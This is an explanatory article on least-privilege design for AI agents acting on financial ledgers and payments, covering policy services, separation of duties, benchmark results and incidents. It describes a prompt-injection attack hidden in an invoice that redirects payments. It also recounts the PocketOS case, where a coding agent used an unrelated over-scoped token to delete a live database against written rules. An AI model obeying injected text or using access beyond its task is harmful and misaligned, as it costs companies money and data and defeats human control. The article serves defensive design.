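# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents that act on financial systems of record

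## Ledgers, credentials and the principle of least privilege

Companies have begun to use AI agents for clerical work in finance, such as matching invoices to orders, preparing payments and drafting journal entries. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. To act on a firm's accounts, it needs a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that a system accepts as proof of permission to do certain things. Under the principle of least privilege, a rule of computer security from the 1970s, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Which permissions an agent's job requires is not always obvious, because a company can arrange the same work in different ways. It can give the agent a credential that lets it write to the ledger, or one that only lets it read the ledger and submit requests for changes, which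 a separate service checks and enters.

The fullest recent figures on agents in finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The share using agents to support decisions was also 80%. Agents carried out actions within preset rules at 46% of firms, needed human approval for certain actions at 22%, and started and finished actions with little human involvement at 2%. One firm can fall into several of these groups, so the figures don't show what share of agents only advise. The law firm Lewis Silkin says in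 its summary, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), that most deployed agents recommend while people decide and execute. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or executing trades, or planned to in the coming year. Organizations in general may be bolder than UK financial firms. In EY's (2026) survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 21% cited agents that initiate financial transactions.

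### Systems of record

A system of record holds the entries a firm treats as the authoritative account of money owed, held or paid. The usual examples are general ledgers, payroll systems and core banking systems (the software that stores a bank's customer balances). The same figures appear in spreadsheets, dashboards and reports, but when one of these disagrees with the ledger, staff normally correct the copy.

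This status makes a wrong entry a different kind of error from a wrong answer in a chat. If a chatbot misstates what a company owes a supplier, the debt doesn't change, and the reader can check the figure or ignore it. But once an agent posts the wrong figure to the ledger, people who never saw the agent's work start to rely on it. The treasurer uses it to plan next week's cash and the accountant uses it in the tax return, so the error may be in several documents by the time someone notices.

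Accountants normally correct a wrong ledger entry by posting a reversing entry, which has the same size and the opposite effect, and then posting the correct one. They keep the wrong entry because deleting it would destroy the evidence of what happened. Suppose an agent records a $2,500 invoice as $25,000. The books show $25,000 as both an expense and a debt, $22,500 too much in each account. The reversing entry takes $25,000 off both accounts, a new entry adds $2,500 to both, and all three entries stay on file.

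That takes staff time, but it works as long as the error is only in the books. Once the bank has sent money to the wrong account, correcting the ledger doesn't bring it back. The company has to either ask its bank to recall the payment or pursue the recipient, and a thief will often have emptied the account by then.

### How an agent reaches the ledger

A language model produces only text. It acts through a surrounding program, often called a harness, which offers it a list of tools. A payment typically goes as follows:

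1. The harness gives the model its instructions, the invoice and a description of each tool, for instance a "create payment" tool that takes a supplier, an amount and a bank account.
2. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the fields.
3. The harness turns the request into a call to the accounting system and attaches the credential.
4. The accounting system checks that the credential is valid and covers the operation, and carries it out.
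5. The harness returns the result to the model as more text, and the model chooses its next step.

In a careful setup, the credential is stored in the harness or a separate secrets store, outside the model's context. This guards against theft of the credential but does little to prevent misuse, because the harness attaches it to any valid request the model writes. In practice, the agent can do anything the credential permits.

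The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources it allows. One scope might cover only reading supplier invoices, while another might also cover creating payments from a particular bank account. A write credential is one whose scope includes changing the system of record or moving money. The check at step 4 concerns validity and scope, so if the scope includes creating payments, a payment to the wrong supplier still passes.

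Unlike ordinary accounting software, agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text in a document, message or web page that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a company might receive a $4,800 PDF invoice from a real supplier whose email account a thief has broken into. The thief has added a sentence below the total, in white type on the white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the reader should update the account number before paying. A clerk would not see the sentence, but the agent's software extracts all the text in the file and passes it to the model along with the company's own instructions, and models do not reliably separate the two. If the model follows the thief's sentence, the agent changes the supplier's bank details and pays the thief. The thief never accessed the accounting system, and every call the agent made to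 it carried a valid credential and stayed within scope.

### Older ideas about access and integrity

Much of this problem predates language models. The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege.

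Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when designers tend to forget about it. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They also wanted systems to deny access by default. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and normal use may never reveal it.

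The same paper describes a "protected subsystem", which is very close to the arrangement that now interests builders of finance agents. Only the subsystem's own programs can directly access certain data, and everyone else must call those programs at specified entry points. The owner can impose any rule that a programmer can write, such as requiring two users to agree before a file changes.

Logging everything and fixing what goes wrong is not an adequate substitute for these controls. Saltzer and Schroeder called this approach "compromise recording". Their example was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the damage to the cabinet reveals the theft. They noted that computer systems rarely relied on the method, since a clever attacker can undo the traces. With payments, even a perfect log shows the loss only after the money has gone.

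Three years earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, had described the component that does the checking. This reference monitor stands between programs and the data they request, and checks each attempted access against a record of what each program may do. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. The last condition is a strong reason not to use a language model as the monitor, since nobody can test a model on every document it might read. A short program that compares amounts and account numbers is much more likely to meet that condition.

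Neither least privilege nor a monitor does much about a program that has a permission for good reasons and uses it for the wrong party. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about this problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

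Hardy argued that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler gained the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and no way to specify which one to use. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a particular file and authorizes its holder to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only through a capability supplied by the user, and a user with no right to the billing file could not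 supply one for it.

An invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It takes the bank account number from the supplier's document and pays that account using the company's credential. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the security software vendor Semgrep, draws the same parallel for AI agents in general and recommends capabilities as the solution. For payments, capabilities are probably only part of the solution. The agent has to pay whatever account a supplier really uses, and permission to create payments does not establish that the account on an invoice belongs to the supplier. The payment system also has to compare the account number with a record that the invoice cannot alter.

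In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that computer security had concentrated on secrecy, which the military needed, and had neglected the integrity (correctness) of data, which businesses needed more. The paper prompted a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

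A well-formed transaction is a change that keeps the data valid. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, users can change important data only by running procedures that someone has examined and certified, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. The model was double-entry bookkeeping, in which every change to one account needs a matching change to another, so a lone edit shows up as an imbalance. Separation of duties divides a task among people. In a purchase, one person authorizes the order, others record the arrival of the goods and of the invoice, and another authorizes payment only if the earlier steps agree. Fraud then requires several people to conspire. The person who certifies a procedure is also not allowed to run it.

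An agent with unrestricted write access to the ledger has more freedom than a well-run company gives its clerks. Separation of duties is also less effective with agents, because two agents that use the same model and read the same doctored invoice may well make the same mistake for the same reason, which two clerks seldom do. A second agent is therefore a weaker check than a second person or a fixed rule in software.

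### One company, two designs

A hypothetical company's agent handles 200 supplier invoices a day, averaging $2,500 each, or about $500,000 in total. Company policy allows automatic payments of up to $5,000 each to known suppliers at known bank accounts, with a daily limit of $600,000. That limit leaves room for 40 more average-sized invoices on a busy day.

The company could give the agent the accounting system's write key and put the payment policy in its instructions. The agent would read each invoice, judge whether the payment fits the policy, and create it. This setup is quick to build, has few parts to maintain, and would probably work on most days. But the limits would exist only in the agent's instructions, with nothing to enforce them. The doctored $4,800 invoice is under the $5,000 limit and comes from a known supplier. If the agent believes the hidden sentence, it can use the same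 key to mark the thief's account as known and then pay it.

Alternatively, the company could give the agent a proposal-only credential. The agent could read invoices and supplier records and submit proposals to a single address, the proposal endpoint. A proposal is a structured request for one exact change, such as paying $4,800 to a specific supplier, account and invoice. It has no effect until a separate program, the policy service, accepts and executes it. Only the policy service holds the write credential. It checks each proposal against the rules, then allows it, refers it to a person, or denies it. Every change by the agent then goes through one place, an arrangement called a single write path or choke point.

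The agent in this design is as easy to fool as before and may well propose a payment to the thief's account. But the policy service compares that account with the supplier record, finds no match and refers the payment to a person. The hidden sentence never reaches the service as an instruction, because the rules act only on the proposal's supplier, amount and account fields.

This design requires the company to build, secure and run another service, and if that service stops, the agent's payments stop too. Someone also has to turn a policy written for clerks into rules exact enough for software, and the service blocks only the payments that break those rules. If the agent misreads a $1,400 invoice from a known supplier as $4,100, the proposal still meets every condition in the company's policy, and the service will make the payment unless it also checks the amount against the purchase order.

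## Why a policy is only advice when the agent can write directly

Both designs can use the same payment policy, but they differ in how much the agent could do if it didn't follow the policy.

The example company's write key lets an agent make a payment of any size to any account and edit any supplier's bank details. Company policy is narrower, permitting only payments that qualify for automatic approval or that a person has approved. Putting the policy in the agent's instructions may make other operations rare, but they all remain possible because the accounting system checks the key and doesn't receive the instructions.

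Now suppose the agent can only submit proposals, and let C be the set of changes that the policy service accepts. The agent can make any change in C, plus any change it can make by another route, such as a second key. If the service's rules are correct, C is the same as P. If there is also no other route, the agent can make only the changes in P, however badly it reasons and whatever a doctored invoice leads it to attempt.

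This claim is about what is possible, so a year of good behavior by an agent with the write key would not refute it. It does rest on several premises, any of which could be false.

### Testing the premises

The argument holds only if A is larger than P. If the accounting system could issue a credential whose scope was exactly P, the company could give that to the agent and skip the extra service. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) point out in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that extensions to OAuth, a common standard for issuing limited access tokens, can carry quite fine restrictions. These restrictions help only if the issuer knows the agent's assignment and the receiving system can enforce them. Such tokens are a poor fit for payment policies because P changes during the day. A $4,000 payment to a known supplier is inside P in the morning but outside it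 once the agent has paid out $598,000 of its $600,000 daily limit. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) observes that a rule that depends on earlier steps can be enforced only at runtime, when the agent tries to act. A bank may offer its own daily limit, which helps by making A smaller, but the bank is unlikely to know which supplier sent the invoice.

The argument also depends on the agent being liable to choose something outside P. Clerks are liable to do this too, and companies often give them more access than policy lets them use. But a clerk who abuses that access risks dismissal or prosecution, and works slowly enough for others to notice. Millstone and colleagues add that a person opens a record and chooses what to carry elsewhere, whereas an agent with the same credential can collect every record it can reach.

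The service's rules also have to be correct. Suppose the service checks the amount in a proposal against a $5,000 limit but ignores the currency field. It will accept a payment of £5,000, which is worth more than $5,000, so C is larger than P. In the design of Millstone and colleagues, the guarantee excludes any operation or field that the check doesn't cover, and the company must block such calls or control them separately. Software enforces only the limits that someone wrote down, so a person still has to choose the right ones.

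The assumption that the agent has no other route to the system of record is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. Even if the policy service has no flaws, one forgotten key in a configuration file is enough to defeat Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation.

Even when all the premises hold, the excess authority still exists, because the policy service's credential allows all of A. The company has moved that credential from the agent to a program that is closer to Anderson's reference monitor. P also includes some wrong payments, such as the $4,100 payment for the misread $1,400 invoice, and enforcing P perfectly doesn't prevent them.

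### Four places for the check

A company can put its policy check in the agent's prompt, in code inside the agent's own process, in a gateway in front of the tool, or in the only service that holds the write credential.

| Place | What it binds | What it leaves to the agent's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing; it makes some actions less likely | Following the policy at all |
| Code in the agent's process | Calls that pass through that code | Not reaching the key or the accounting system with another tool |
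| Gateway | Calls that pass through the gateway | Using the gateway, if the agent also has a key that works without it |
| Service with the only write credential | Every write by the agent | Proposing accurate changes, and proposing them on time |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides the positions more finely, into six, and describes a trade-off between them. Checks near the resource have stronger enforcement but less context than checks near the model. In the example company, the agent may have read the email in which a manager explained why this month's bill is higher, but the policy service receives only a supplier, an amount and an account number.

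*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a prompt as something that changes how likely an agent is to take each action without preventing any of them. It also distinguishes voluntary compliance from enforced compliance. Suppose a company writes a flawless rule checker, gives it to the agent as a tool, and instructs the agent to call it before every payment. This design is less safe than it looks if the agent can skip the call and still pay, because compliance is then voluntary and the checker, like the prompt, is only advice.

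The agent's process might include a few lines of code around the "create payment" tool that reject any amount over $5,000. The model can't edit those lines, so for an agent with a handful of fixed tools, the check is a real control and easy to add. It is much weaker if the agent can also run commands or write programs, as coding agents normally can, because the agent can then search the machine for the key. The check also covers only this agent, so a second agent with the same key has no limit unless someone remembers to copy the code.

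A gateway is a separate program that receives each call, checks it and forwards it. How well it can enforce a policy depends on who holds the credential. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the software company Redpanda, kept the credential behind the gateway, where the agent could not use it directly. They ran 3,621 trials with four models on imitation versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, agents with the rules only in their prompt committed a violation in 57.6% of trials, and adding the gateway reduced this to 0.2%. Violations included protected data reaching the model as well as forbidden changes, so 57.6% is not the rate of forbidden changes alone. Redpanda also runs a production version of the design, so it has an interest in the result. The tests left out lasting human approvals and limits on totals, which a payment policy would almost always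 need.

A policy service with the only write credential differs from a simple gateway mainly because, after checking a request, it makes the change itself instead of forwarding the agent's call. It also tracks the day's total and who has approved what. A gateway that held the credential and did all this would be a policy service. Neither can act on a request the agent fails to send, so if the agent overlooks an invoice, the supplier goes unpaid.

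### How well an instruction holds

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested instructions as the only control. Three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Jing gave each model 150 cases five times and recorded whether it chose to carry out the operation, ask for confirmation or refuse. Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 produced a readable decision. Thirty of the cases were openly dangerous operations, such as deleting protected files. The models permitted these operations in 349 of 447 decisions (78.1%).

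That number is less serious than it looks, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone might approve its own request. The prompt told the models to do roughly that, and if a person had been answering the requests, some of those operations would have been stopped. GPT-6 Astra never refused, so it was counted as allowing 100% of the dangerous cases, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of its decisions over the whole set. The other two models also asked needlessly, with Claude Opus 5 requesting confirmation in 28.0% of calls on harmless operations and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 62.7%.

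The variation between runs probably matters more to a company that wants a fixed limit. Jing set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, but the five runs of a case still agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. So if a company puts its $5,000 limit in a prompt, seeing the agent decline one $6,000 invoice doesn't establish that the limit works.

Jing, an independent researcher working alone, tested one prompt on commands for a Windows computer, with no ledger or payments. The models judged each request in isolation, whereas a finance agent would encounter it in the middle of a longer task. The 78.1% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often such an agent would break a payment rule. A set of controls outside the model let through far fewer attacks than the prompt, which Jing used as a baseline. The paper also cites a 2026 standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that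 publishes software security guidance, which requires that application logic or a policy engine, never the model, enforce access decisions for agents.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

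The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups appeared to be deleted too.

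PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually did recover the data, as Crane later confirmed, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*.

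Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older API that the agent called deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API and now also delays the deletion of backups. It said it would reconsider the screens for creating tokens so that users can see how much access each token gives.

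Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but hadn't made the choice obvious. Those tokens don't restrict what the holder can do within that scope, which is the limit Crane wanted, so a token for PocketOS's live environment alone could probably still have deleted the live volume.

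PocketOS also had written safety rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule arguably covered the deletion only in spirit, and its effect depended on how the agent interpreted it. Crane's conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" holds without the agent's widely noticed written "confession" that it had broken every rule. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

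This was an infrastructure failure, and no ledger changed. The same reasoning applies to financial systems because it doesn't depend on what the operations are. P was changing web domains, A was everything in the account, and PocketOS didn't know how large A was. A finance team could make the same mistake with a bank token that it created to download statements but that also permits payments. The team would be worse off in one respect, because Railway could restore the data and add a delay, while a company can't delay a payment that has already reached another bank. A policy service would not have protected PocketOS as long as the agent could find that token.

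### Errors without an attacker

Nobody attacked PocketOS, and ordinary accounting work gives an agent many chances to make mistakes without an attack. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. Accounting experts invented ten companies, each at month-end, with ledgers, spreadsheets and PDFs. The tasks included reconciling accounts, posting transactions and calculating accruals (costs that a company has incurred but not yet paid). The test design included deliberate contradictions in the files for a careful accountant to catch, but no hidden instructions.

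The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Each model attempted each task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a completely correct answer on any attempt.

In one of the errors, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released a restricted balance of $15,000. An agent with a write key could have posted that release directly to the ledger, whereas a policy service could have required a reference to the donor's approval on file, which the agent didn't have.

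Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Reasoning errors caused 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and none came from misusing a tool. The researchers also tested a second harness, built with the finance software company Ramp, that restricted the list of tools and validated the inputs to each call. Input validation does little to prevent accounting errors made through valid calls, and the harness raised scores by an average of only 1.2 percentage points.

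These tasks were much harder than paying a routine invoice. Benchek and colleagues chose them partly because earlier models had done badly on them, and left out any task that required asking a person for help. The results are weak evidence of how many of the example company's 200 daily invoices an agent would get wrong.

Scores have also risen quickly. By late November, *APEX Benchmarks* from Mercor, which runs the test, listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Fable 5.2 at 70.4%. The set had shrunk to 100 tasks by then, so these scores are not exactly comparable with July's. Consistency is still a problem, as the best models fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*.

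AccountingBench, an older test now mostly of historical interest, shows how errors build up when an agent keeps the books for a long time. In 2025 the research company Penrose had models close the monthly accounts of a real software business over a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of a human accountant's balances. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding the source data, then struggled to correct them, and the mistakes compounded.

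### When direct access is reasonable

Much of this evidence concerns models that newer ones have surpassed, which raises the question of whether better models will solve the problem. In September, Mercor (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got 56.3% of tasks right in all four runs of a professional-services test. Better models should act outside P less often. They are also the main remedy for mistakes inside P, because a policy service will let most of them through.

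Better models would break the policy less often, but that wouldn't limit the size of each violation. The example company handles about 50,000 invoices a year. If its agent broke the policy on one in 10,000, there would be five violations a year, and with the write key any of them could be as large as the bank balance. With a working policy service, the most the agent could pay out in a day without a person's approval is $600,000, all of it to known suppliers at known accounts. The company could probably recover much of that or deduct it from later bills. PocketOS was already paying for what Crane called the flagship model.

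Good instructions are worth having in either design. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system for running agents that combines advisory rules in the prompt with hard checks when the agent calls a tool. The advisory rules let the agent plan around its limits and are meant to prevent most violations, while the hard checks are meant to catch the rest. In the example company, an agent that knows the $5,000 limit will waste less staff time on proposals that the service would refuse. Some policies are also hard to write as code. "Query anything that looks unusual for this supplier" is a sensible instruction but too vague for software to enforce, so it belongs in the prompt, provided the company accepts that the agent will sometimes miss things.

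A better argument for direct access is that one key and a prompt take far less work than a separate service, and enforcement also gets in the way of legitimate tasks. When Millstone and colleagues added their gateway, the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. But the share of work that was both useful and free of violations rose by about 22 percentage points in their paired analysis, which suggests that many of the earlier successes had involved a violation. A key and a prompt are fine for a prototype that runs on a copy of the ledger. They may also be enough where the accounting system itself stores the agent's entries as drafts until another user approves them, as long as the agent's key can't approve drafts too.

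Some tasks are too small to justify a policy service. An agent that sorts expenses into categories can have write access to the category field if an accountant can easily change the entries back. An agent that buys stationery with a $200 prepaid card doesn't need a policy service either, because the card already limits the loss. In each case the company can tolerate the worst thing the credential allows, even if the agent does it repeatedly before anyone checks. Companies should base that judgment on the credential rather than the task, because a credential can allow more than its task requires, as did the token that PocketOS had created only to manage web domains.

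## Sorting operations into reading, proposing and committing

To judge a credential by what it allows, a company needs a list of the operations it covers. The company can follow a few real invoices from arrival to payment and record every lookup and change to learn which operations the task needs. It can then check the accounting system's technical documentation for the operations the system accepts, which is usually a much longer list. PocketOS skipped this second check for its web-domain token.

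Each operation then goes into one of three classes:

- Reading returns information and leaves the system of record as it was.
- Proposing creates a request or draft that has no effect until a person or program with separate authority accepts it.
- Committing changes the system of record, moves money, or sets off a change that will happen without anyone deciding again.

The name of a call is a poor guide to whether it reads, proposes or commits. A better test is to suppose that nobody touches the system for a week afterwards. The operation is committing if the call would change a ledger or bank balance by the end of that week, or send the next payment somewhere else. The agent's credential should cover only reading and proposing, and any operation counts as committing until someone has examined it.

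The *AI Governance Framework* (2026), which members of the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) wrote for financial firms, recommends a similar exercise. Its measure MI-18, the *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, tells firms to keep a matrix of every interface and data source that each type of agent can use, with a business reason for each. In its sample roles, a compliance agent can read transactions but can't approve or modify them, and a risk agent can analyze but can't execute decisions. MI-18 also describes something very close to the proposing class. When an agent's code runs in an isolated environment, it should produce "a proposal, not an effect", and applying the result is a separate step.

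None of those sample roles is an accounts payable agent. For the example company, the list might look like this:

| Operation | Class | What it changes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Read | Nothing | The agent |
| Match to purchase order | Read | Nothing, unless saving the match makes the invoice payable | The agent |
| Draft payment | Propose | Nothing until release | The agent |
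| Create supplier | Commit | Whom the company can pay | A person |
| Change supplier bank details | Commit | Where later payments go | A person |
| Post journal entry | Commit | Ledger balances | A person, except for entries that record an automatic payment |
| Release payment | Commit | Cash in the bank | The policy service within the automatic limits, otherwise a person |
| Reverse entry | Commit | Ledger balances, and sometimes whether an invoice looks unpaid | A person |
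| Close period | Commit | Whether anyone can still post to that month | A person, without a proposal from the agent |

An operation's class depends on what it does, while the last column depends on company policy. A $20 payment is therefore a committing operation even though no person needs to see it. The agent can still do most of the work on committing operations. For instance, it can propose a new supplier with the name, address and tax number filled in, which a person then accepts or rejects. The agent has no reason to propose closing an accounting period, which happens twelve times a year, so the proposal endpoint needn't accept that request.

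### Operations that are easy to misplace

Creating a draft counts as proposing only if the draft stays a draft until someone acts. Some systems post drafts automatically after a set delay unless a reviewer objects, so a payment that the agent drafts on Friday evening may go out on Monday whether or not anyone has looked at it. In those systems, creating a draft is a committing operation. The delay has some value, like Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but only if staff review the queue in time. Scheduled payment runs raise the same problem. If a run at four o'clock pays every invoice with the status "approved", then setting that status commits the money.

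These settings can also change after the company has sorted its operations. An administrator who switches on automatic posting gives write access to every agent that can create drafts, without changing any credentials. The company must therefore recheck the classes whenever someone changes how drafts and approvals work.

Changes to master data, the standing information that many transactions share, can redirect payments even though they may look like clerical upkeep. Replacing a supplier's bank account number with a thief's moves no money at the time and changes no ledger balance, but every later payment to that supplier goes to the thief. The National Law Review (2026) lists changed beneficiaries among the agent risks that concern banks.

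In the example company, such an edit would also defeat the policy service, which compares the account in each proposal with the supplier record, because the two would match. If the supplier sends ten average invoices a month, the company pays the thief $25,000 a month, and each payment satisfies every rule. Less obvious fields, such as the supplier's phone number, need the same protection. If staff confirm new bank details by calling the number on file, an agent that can edit that number can direct the call to the thief.

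Reading doesn't change the ledger, but it can still do harm because financial systems hold salaries, bank details and unannounced results. An agent that can read this data and send email can leak it, and an attacker may hide an instruction to do so in an invoice. FINOS warns that a list of permitted commands limits what an agent can execute but not what it can disclose, and recommends adding controls on outgoing data. Proposals can also leak data. If the payment reference is free text that the recipient will see, the agent could put another supplier's prices in it. The example company should limit read access to the invoices, orders and supplier records used for the task, and have the policy service build the payment reference from the invoice number.

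Reversing an entry does damage if the original was right, even though accountants routinely use reversals to correct mistakes. Suppose the company has paid a $2,500 invoice and the agent, misreading a reminder from the supplier, reverses the entry for the payment. The money has still gone, but the ledger now shows the invoice as unpaid, and the next payment run may pay it again. If the agent reverses a genuine $200,000 expense on the last day of the quarter, reported profit before tax is $200,000 too high until someone notices. The only thing an agent can safely undo alone is its own proposal, which it can withdraw before the policy service has acted on it.

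### Duties that one identity should not combine

Some operations are much more dangerous together than apart. A clerk who can create suppliers but can't pay them has little opportunity to steal, and so does a clerk who can pay only the suppliers that others have created. A clerk who can do both can invent a supplier, give it a friend's bank account and pay it. The accounting rule against this is segregation of duties, which Clark and Wilson brought into computer security as separation of duties. In accounts payable, no single identity should be able to do both halves of any of these pairs:

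- create a supplier and release payments to it
- change a supplier's bank details and release payments to it
- post journal entries and reconcile the bank account, since a false entry could explain away missing money
- reopen a closed period and post entries to it
- propose a change and approve it

The rule has legal weight for companies listed in the United States. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their management to report each year on whether internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor also examines the controls under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US group affiliated with the accountants' professional body, lists segregation of duties, approvals and reconciliations among the activities that make up internal control. If an agent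 can both create and pay suppliers, management has to show that some other control would catch a fake supplier in time, even though the Act predates AI agents and doesn't list which duties must be kept apart.

Control AC-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is the matching computer security rule. It requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then define access permissions that keep them separate. NIST notes that violations can span several systems, so an organization should consider all of them together. For example, if an agent creates suppliers in the accounting system and releases payments through the bank's website, a review of either system alone would miss the problem.

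The policy service complicates this because its credential covers both halves of every forbidden pair, so the company has to separate the decisions. The service can require one person to approve a new supplier and another to approve the first payment before it pays that supplier automatically. Without such a rule, the agent could propose a fake supplier, a busy clerk could approve it, and the service would then pay it up to $5,000 at a time without human approval.

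### Why a second agent is not a second person

A company that has one agent prepare payments and another approve them may appear to comply with AC-5, which allows an organization to divide functions among "different individuals or roles". But the control is meant to make abuse difficult without collusion, which works only if the two parties are unlikely to fail together.

Suppose two reviewers each miss one doctored invoice in ten. If their misses are independent, one in 100 gets past both. If the approving agent misses every invoice that fooled the preparing agent, one in ten still gets through, the same as with a single reviewer. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice are probably closer to the second case. A thief can also test a sentence hidden in the invoice on a publicly available model until it works, or add another sentence addressed to the approving agent.

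The two agents may also have the same administrator. Someone who writes both sets of instructions needs no accomplice to make one agent propose a payment and the other approve it.

FINOS is more favorable to the idea. MI-18 recommends that several agents of different types take part in approving high-risk operations, so that no agent completes one alone. It also calls for human approval above set risk thresholds. A checking agent can be a useful filter, especially if it runs on a different model and receives the purchase order and supplier record but never the invoice text. The company should treat the checking agent's output as part of the proposal and leave approval to a fixed rule or a person.

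### Where firms have drawn the line

Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, lets an agent assemble payments but not release them. Coupa (2026) announced in August that in its first five weeks, its batch agent had run 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. All of them came from one customer, according to CFOtech US. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reports that a person or a separate system must approve the release before the money moves.

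The average batch held about 170 payments worth $1.4 million in total, and an approver who checks only that total could easily miss one altered account number. If the separate system releases batches without checking them, creating a batch is itself a committing operation. Coupa's figures are self-reported by the vendor and cover volume and savings but not error rates.

Other products give agents more freedom. Coupa also lets outside agents connect to its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools. These agents can read and write data with the user's permissions, so an agent working for a manager who has too many permissions will also have too many. Oracle (2026) advertises finance applications whose agents "make and execute decisions" within business processes. A buyer would have to find out which of those decisions commit the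 company to anything.

In October 2026, US banks and brokers had to decide what agents they didn't control could do, because customers had begun giving their passwords to assistants such as Meta's Muse. The National Law Review explains that an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks the same to the bank as the customer and has the same permissions. The bank therefore can't let the agent read the balance while blocking it from making payments.

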